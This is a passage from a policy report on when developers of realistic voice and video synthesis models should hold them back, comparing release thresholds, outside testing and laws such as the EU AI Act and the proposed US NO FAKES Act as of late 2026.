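| Task | A role-played phone call in which a caller with a familiar voice asks for money |
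| Comparison | A human caller, the best voice model available for download now, and the best one from January 2025 |
| Margin | The test must rule out a ten-point increase in compliance over the best current download, in both age groups |
| Action | Publish the weights if the model passes, and offer only hosted access to vetted customers if it fails or the result is unclear |
| Expiry date | Six months after the test, or sooner if a more convincing model becomes available for download |

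The population tested matters because accuracy can fall steeply with age, as it did among phone users in the portrait study. A developer that tested only young volunteers could pass a model that easily deceives older people.

Specifying the task and comparison in advance prevents a developer from choosing the most flattering ones later. Switching from single clips to pairs can change the conclusion, and a new model can look alarming compared with a human voice but unremarkable compared with its closest rival. The comparison with January 2025 keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed, though it doesn't decide the release in this example. The developer should say beforehand how large a total increase would lead it to reconsider the ten-point margin.

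The margin should depend on what happens if the developer is wrong. Ten points might be tolerable for a hosted service that can block a scammer within hours, but too generous for weights that stay in circulation for years. OpenAI already sets some "indicative thresholds" for performance before testing, though it combines the scores with other evidence and judgement. Some judgement is probably unavoidable here too, but a developer that departs from its published margin should at least explain why.

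The action has to match what the developer can still control. Monitoring for misuse is a reasonable response to a borderline result for a hosted model, but a developer can't monitor a model that people run on their own laptops.

The result needs an expiry date because it can become outdated in either direction. A better open model may make further delay pointless, or new phone software may make release safer. Users may also find ways to make an old model more convincing. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, which may be too slow for voice models, given that Kyutai reversed its policy on cloning in about six months.

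## Who should set the threshold?

Setting a threshold means deciding how to test a model, what result is unacceptable and what the developer must do about it. These decisions call for different kinds of knowledge. Someone who runs listening experiments can judge whether a test was fair, but has no special authority on how much extra fraud other people should put up with. So far developers have mostly made all three decisions themselves, and when they held a model back they seldom said what result would have led them to release it.

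### Developers and their conflict of interest

A developer can test a model before outsiders know it exists and act on a bad result the same day. Some developers also introduce safeguards long before any law requires them. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) mention in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* that the voice-cloning company Lyrebird already made users speak particular phrases, to make it harder to clone someone's voice without consent. OpenAI and xAI now use much the same check.

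Ovadya and Whittlestone also quote Google's policy at the time of reviewing research for potential abuse before sharing it. Google considered the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work was, and how it could reduce the risk. These factors are sensible, but Google set no thresholds for them, so nobody outside the company could predict which models it would hold back or notice if it had relaxed its standards.

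Developers can use a claim of human parity to advertise a speech model, but the claim is also an obvious reason to withhold the model. Microsoft claimed parity for VALL-E 2 and kept the model closed, so the two uses didn't conflict. They would conflict if a parity result automatically restricted release. The developer would then want listeners to be fooled in the test it advertises and to notice the difference in the test it submits for review. Both results can be easy to get because, as Chiang and colleagues found, changing the listeners can create or remove a gap.

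One remedy is to require a company that advertises human parity to treat its model as indistinguishable when deciding on release, unless a better test shows otherwise. This rule would cost almost nothing to run, but it might lead developers to publish fewer listening tests and make vaguer boasts, like Block's about Dessa.

Self-interest can also lead a developer to withhold a model. A company that sells a voice as a hosted service has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, however human the voice sounds. Ovadya and Whittlestone list concentrated power as a risk of restricting research, because a few groups would then control how the technology develops. Outsiders therefore can't correct for a developer's bias by assuming that the developer is always too willing to release.

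### Evaluators, researchers and standards bodies

Outside evaluators have less reason to want a particular result, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model and can't stop its release. OpenAI chose who could test GPT-2 early, and Block did the same with Dessa, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient.

Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest several ways to make outside review less dependent on individual labs, though they don't argue for any one approach. Funders could pay experts to assess risky research. They could also support a shared system for vetting people who ask for access, which researchers were then doing by "error-prone ad-hoc Googling". Outside bodies could manage standard release procedures, which might limit misuse without concentrating power. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought better procedures could even make research more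 open, since organisations were already withholding work unilaterally.

One proposed template is the institutional review board, a committee that approves research on human participants. It exempts studies with minimal risk, gives slightly riskier ones a quick review and examines the rest in full. A similar board for speech models might exempt a model with a few preset voices, quickly review one that invents new voices, and fully review a voice-cloning model with open weights. However, a review board can suspend an approved study that turns out badly, and a board for speech models could not do the same once people had downloaded the model.

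Researchers often understand a new method before regulators have heard of it, but their field rewards them for realistic output. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) calls it "astounding" how unquestioningly researchers had published large advances in fake media, especially video. It also notes that many groups withheld their code, including the group behind Face2Face, software that transfers one person's facial expressions to another person in a video.

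The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, began considering when to publish in April 2019, two months after OpenAI first withheld GPT-2. In 2021 it recommended that researchers discuss the likely consequences of their work, and that conferences and journals consider those consequences in peer review and review the riskiest papers separately. Its 2023 framework for synthetic media focuses on consent and disclosure. Neither the recommendations nor the framework sets a level of realism at which a developer should hold a model back.

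The nonprofit's staff also contributed to *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021), which explores a problem for any threshold that relies on detectors. As more people get access to a detector, forgers can more easily learn to evade it. Someone therefore has to choose which newsrooms, banks and platforms get it first, and a speech laboratory acting alone is poorly placed to know who needs it most.

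Conferences can reject a paper or demand changes, but they have no power over a developer that doesn't need to publish. Block, for example, announced Dessa on a web page. Norms among researchers probably matter most for university groups, whose members' careers depend on publication, and least for companies with a product to sell.

Standards bodies are better suited to defining a test than to deciding what result is acceptable. A standard for real-or-fake tests, like the ITU's for MUSHRA ratings, would make it harder for a developer to choose a favourable set-up. But the acceptable margin depends on the harm a mistake would cause, and audio engineers have no particular expertise in that. Standards also become outdated, and MUSHRA is already inadequate for evaluating the best synthetic speech.

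### The people who are copied, and the people who are deceived

People whose voices and faces are copied know whether they agreed to it, which listeners and viewers can't tell from the copy. Many of them want Congress to pass the NO FAKES bill, which would give everyone in the United States a property right in their own voice and appearance. An open letter supporting the bill, organised by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, had drawn 16,000 signatures by June (Fuster, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, 2026). In November Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, backed the bill in a New York Times essay, arguing that the principles of copyright and licensing should extend to AI replicas (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

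Performers want control over their likeness and payment for its use, and an agency that negotiates licences could profit from them too. These are fair aims, but they have little to do with how lifelike a model should be. An actor may be delighted with a perfect, licensed clone. And the person who loses money to a cloned voice is usually not the person whose voice was cloned. For example, a right to license her own voice doesn't protect a grandmother from a caller imitating her grandson.

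Groups that represent performers are well placed to help write consent rules, but a limit on realism also needs input from likely fraud victims, the banks and phone companies that could protect them, and people who need a synthetic voice because of illness. This last group has an interest in wider access.

### Perceptual tests already in law

Legislators already use tests of human perception, but they apply them to individual pieces of content. The European Union's AI Act defines a deep fake as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event. The content must also be something that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", as the law firm Covington notes. Anyone who uses an AI system to make a deep fake must disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

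Covington notes that under the draft official guidelines, the user's intent to deceive was irrelevant. The European Outdoor Group reports in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* that the final version mostly keeps the draft approach but gives more weight to context when assessing whether content would falsely appear authentic. The final version also covers subjects that could plausibly exist, so a portrait of an invented person, like those in Nightingale and Farid's study, may count as a deep fake.

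The AI Act has another perceptual test for systems that interact directly with people. Developers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This comes closer to an indistinguishability trigger, because the duty applies when the system isn't obviously a machine. But developers can meet the duty by telling people, and it doesn't limit how lifelike a voice they can release.

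In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 uses a stricter test for images. The act criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Blocked* explained these provisions when the act was still a bill. A generated image qualifies if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the person depicted. This test could exclude a crude but humiliating image.

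Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May, something counts as a digital replica only if it is both "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or appearance. In experimental terms, the second condition is more like a same-speaker judgment than a real-or-fake test, so an obviously synthetic voice might easily meet it, while a flawless invented voice would not.

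None of these laws specifies a percentage, because a court or regulator judges a particular image or recording, whereas a developer has to decide about everything a model might produce. If a reasonable person would take one in ten of a model's images for real, a user who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one such image (1 − 0.9²⁰). A law banning every model that can produce a convincing fake would therefore ban almost all of them, including many whose typical output fools hardly anyone. To turn a content test into a release threshold, legislators would have to specify what share of a model's output may pass as real, and after how much selection by the user.

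According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Union has changed the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material without consent. This restricts tools as well as content. The ban depends mainly on the kind of material and the lack of consent, so a developer can't comply by producing a study that shows people can tell the system's output from real material.

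The NO FAKES bill as introduced would also make a tool's supplier liable, but only if the tool is primarily designed to copy specifically identified people without authorisation, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. The supplier must also know this or deliberately avoid finding out. Dessa's 2019 model of Joe Rogan might have qualified if he hadn't authorised it, since it was built to copy one named man. A general cloning model such as Kyutai's Pocket TTS probably wouldn't, although it can copy far more people. S&P Global (2026) reports that major technology firms support the bill alongside Hollywood and the record industry, and this limit on their liability may be one reason.

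### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Does it limit how lifelike a released model may be? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since 2 August, with the marking duty extended to older systems on 2 December | No, it requires disclosure and marking |
| EU code on marking generated content | Final since July, voluntary | No |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025, voluntary | No, but it covers harmful manipulation |
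| China's labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | No, they require visible and hidden labels |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Law since May 2025 | No, it covers publication of intimate images |
| US NO FAKES bill | Not passed | No, but it would make suppliers of some tools liable |

According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 but left most of the Article 50 transparency duties on schedule. The exception was the duty to mark generated content in a machine-readable way. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with that duty. The Slovenian regulator AKOS makes clear in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the extra time didn't apply to the duties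 on deep fakes and chatbots.

Independent experts drafted the marking code as a voluntary guide to these duties, with help from the EU's AI Office, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). The duties themselves are binding. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the code generally calls for several layers of machine-readable marking, and that fines for breaking the underlying rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

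The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a release threshold. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers that sign it define their own levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and often have to allow outside evaluation. This probably helps explain why OpenAI's framework for complying with European law covers manipulation again. But the systemic-risk commitments are aimed at the most capable models, usually those trained with very large amounts of computing power. A speech model that runs on a laptop would probably fall outside them, even if it fooled many people.

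China's rules require online services to label generated content visibly or audibly and to add hidden information to the file. They build on an earlier regulation that requires a conspicuous label where synthetic content might confuse or mislead the public, which is also a perceptual test. China's approach matters outside China because Chinese companies publish some of the most convincing open speech models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS. But when someone downloads the weights and runs the model at home, no online service is involved to label the output.

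The NO FAKES bill has moved slowly despite broad support. The 2026 version is the fourth in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. It adds a way for people to contest the removal of something they posted, after criticism from open internet groups. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended version in June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office.

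On 30 September Blackburn, a Republican sponsor, asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, a procedure that any one senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz objected on free speech grounds, asking whether the bill might cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The introduced text exempts satire and parody, but courts may have to decide whether a particular work qualifies.

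Politicians have personal interests here too. Fraudsters have imitated some of them, including Biden and Rubio, and some politicians post generated images themselves. They aren't neutral, though that doesn't disqualify them from making the rules.

### Three possible arrangements

A developer could continue to decide alone. It could instead publish a threshold in advance and let outsiders run the test. Or legislators could require a particular test and result before release.

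| | Developer decides alone | Published threshold with outside testing | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days | Weeks or months | Often years to pass, and slow to change |
| Expertise | Best on the model, weaker on fraud and its victims | Good on testing, if evaluators get full access | Good on enforcement, but regulators may need to borrow technical staff |
| Legitimacy | Weak, because outsiders can't check the decision | Better, though the developer may still choose the margin | Strongest, if elected legislators have debated the rule openly |
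| Reach over open weights | The developer's own models, before release | Participating developers, before release | Any developer the country can penalise, but not copies already downloaded |

The one real advantage of leaving the decision to developers is speed, since a developer can act before anyone else has a copy of the model. This matters because wider access to a technology generally can't be undone, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call an "access ratchet". But speed is only useful if the developer wants to be careful, and nothing in this arrangement stops a less cautious company from publishing a better model the next day.

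A legal threshold would bind careless developers too, but the number could soon be out of date. Kyutai reversed its policy on cloning in about six months, while Congress has considered versions of the NO FAKES Act for about three years. A law that required listeners to recognize a synthetic voice 60% of the time would also tie the rule to one kind of test, which developers would learn to pass.

A published threshold with outside testing seems the best of the three for deciding about a particular model. Outsiders could see what result would stop the release and check whether the developer kept its word. But a developer could choose a margin so generous that no model would fail, and independent testing would not fix that. Developers should therefore have to explain the margin and hear from the people a mistake would harm before the test begins.

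Publishing the results can also help criminals. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard, meaning that research draws people towards a harmful use they might not have considered. A report that one downloadable voice persuades 20% more people to hand over a password would help fraudsters choose which voice to use. But the same publicity can push phone companies and platforms to act, as the paper acknowledges. If a model isn't public yet, an evaluator can publish the main result and withhold the scripts that worked best. If people can already download it, it may be better to warn banks and phone companies before publishing, as security researchers do with software flaws.

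The law could support this arrangement without setting the threshold itself. It could require developers of capable voice and video models to publish a threshold, give qualified evaluators access and report the result truthfully, with fines for those who don't. Standards bodies could define the test, and legislators could still ban the few uses that almost everyone considers unacceptable, as the European Union has done with intimate images.

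This would burden small developers. An adequate compliance test may need several hundred people, which Microsoft can afford and a graduate student may not, so a rule meant to restrain powerful companies could leave them as the only ones able to publish. Tiered review would help, with full tests only for models that can copy a chosen voice or are clearly more convincing than those already available. Public funding for evaluators, as Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest for expert reviews, would also help.

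### Models published elsewhere

National rules can't recall a model published in another country, and a file on a foreign server is as easy to download as one at home. A country with strict rules might then lose its own researchers' work while its citizens still get scam calls made with a foreign model. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, where some groups may agree to hold back while others may ignore the agreement and gain an advantage.

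The objection holds for anonymous groups, such as the one that kept a copy of VibeVoice online. A fine based on turnover would do little to deter a group that has none, and regulators may not be able to find its members. But most of the models in this report came from companies or established laboratories, many of which want customers abroad. The AI Act already applies to foreign businesses whose output reaches people in the EU, as Faegre Drinker warns American firms. Its exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover the Article 50 duties, and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that the guidelines specifically address open-source providers.

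Local law can change what a company offers even without a ban, as xAI's exclusion of Illinois suggests. Excluding a state works much less well for downloadable weights than for a hosted service, which can check where its customers are. One person outside Illinois can download the weights and send them to anyone there.

A rule can be useful without stopping every release. Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that careful release could still reduce harm substantially if it slows the rate at which people turn research into tools for misuse. Most of that benefit disappears if an equally good model comes out abroad in the first week. A sensible rule would let a developer ask for an early decision when that happens. This is similar to what they call "evented release", in which a developer waits for a specific event, such as replication by somebody else.

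Countries can also regulate the phone companies and banks that scammers depend on, wherever the model came from. A government that can't agree on a release threshold has good reason to start by regulating them.
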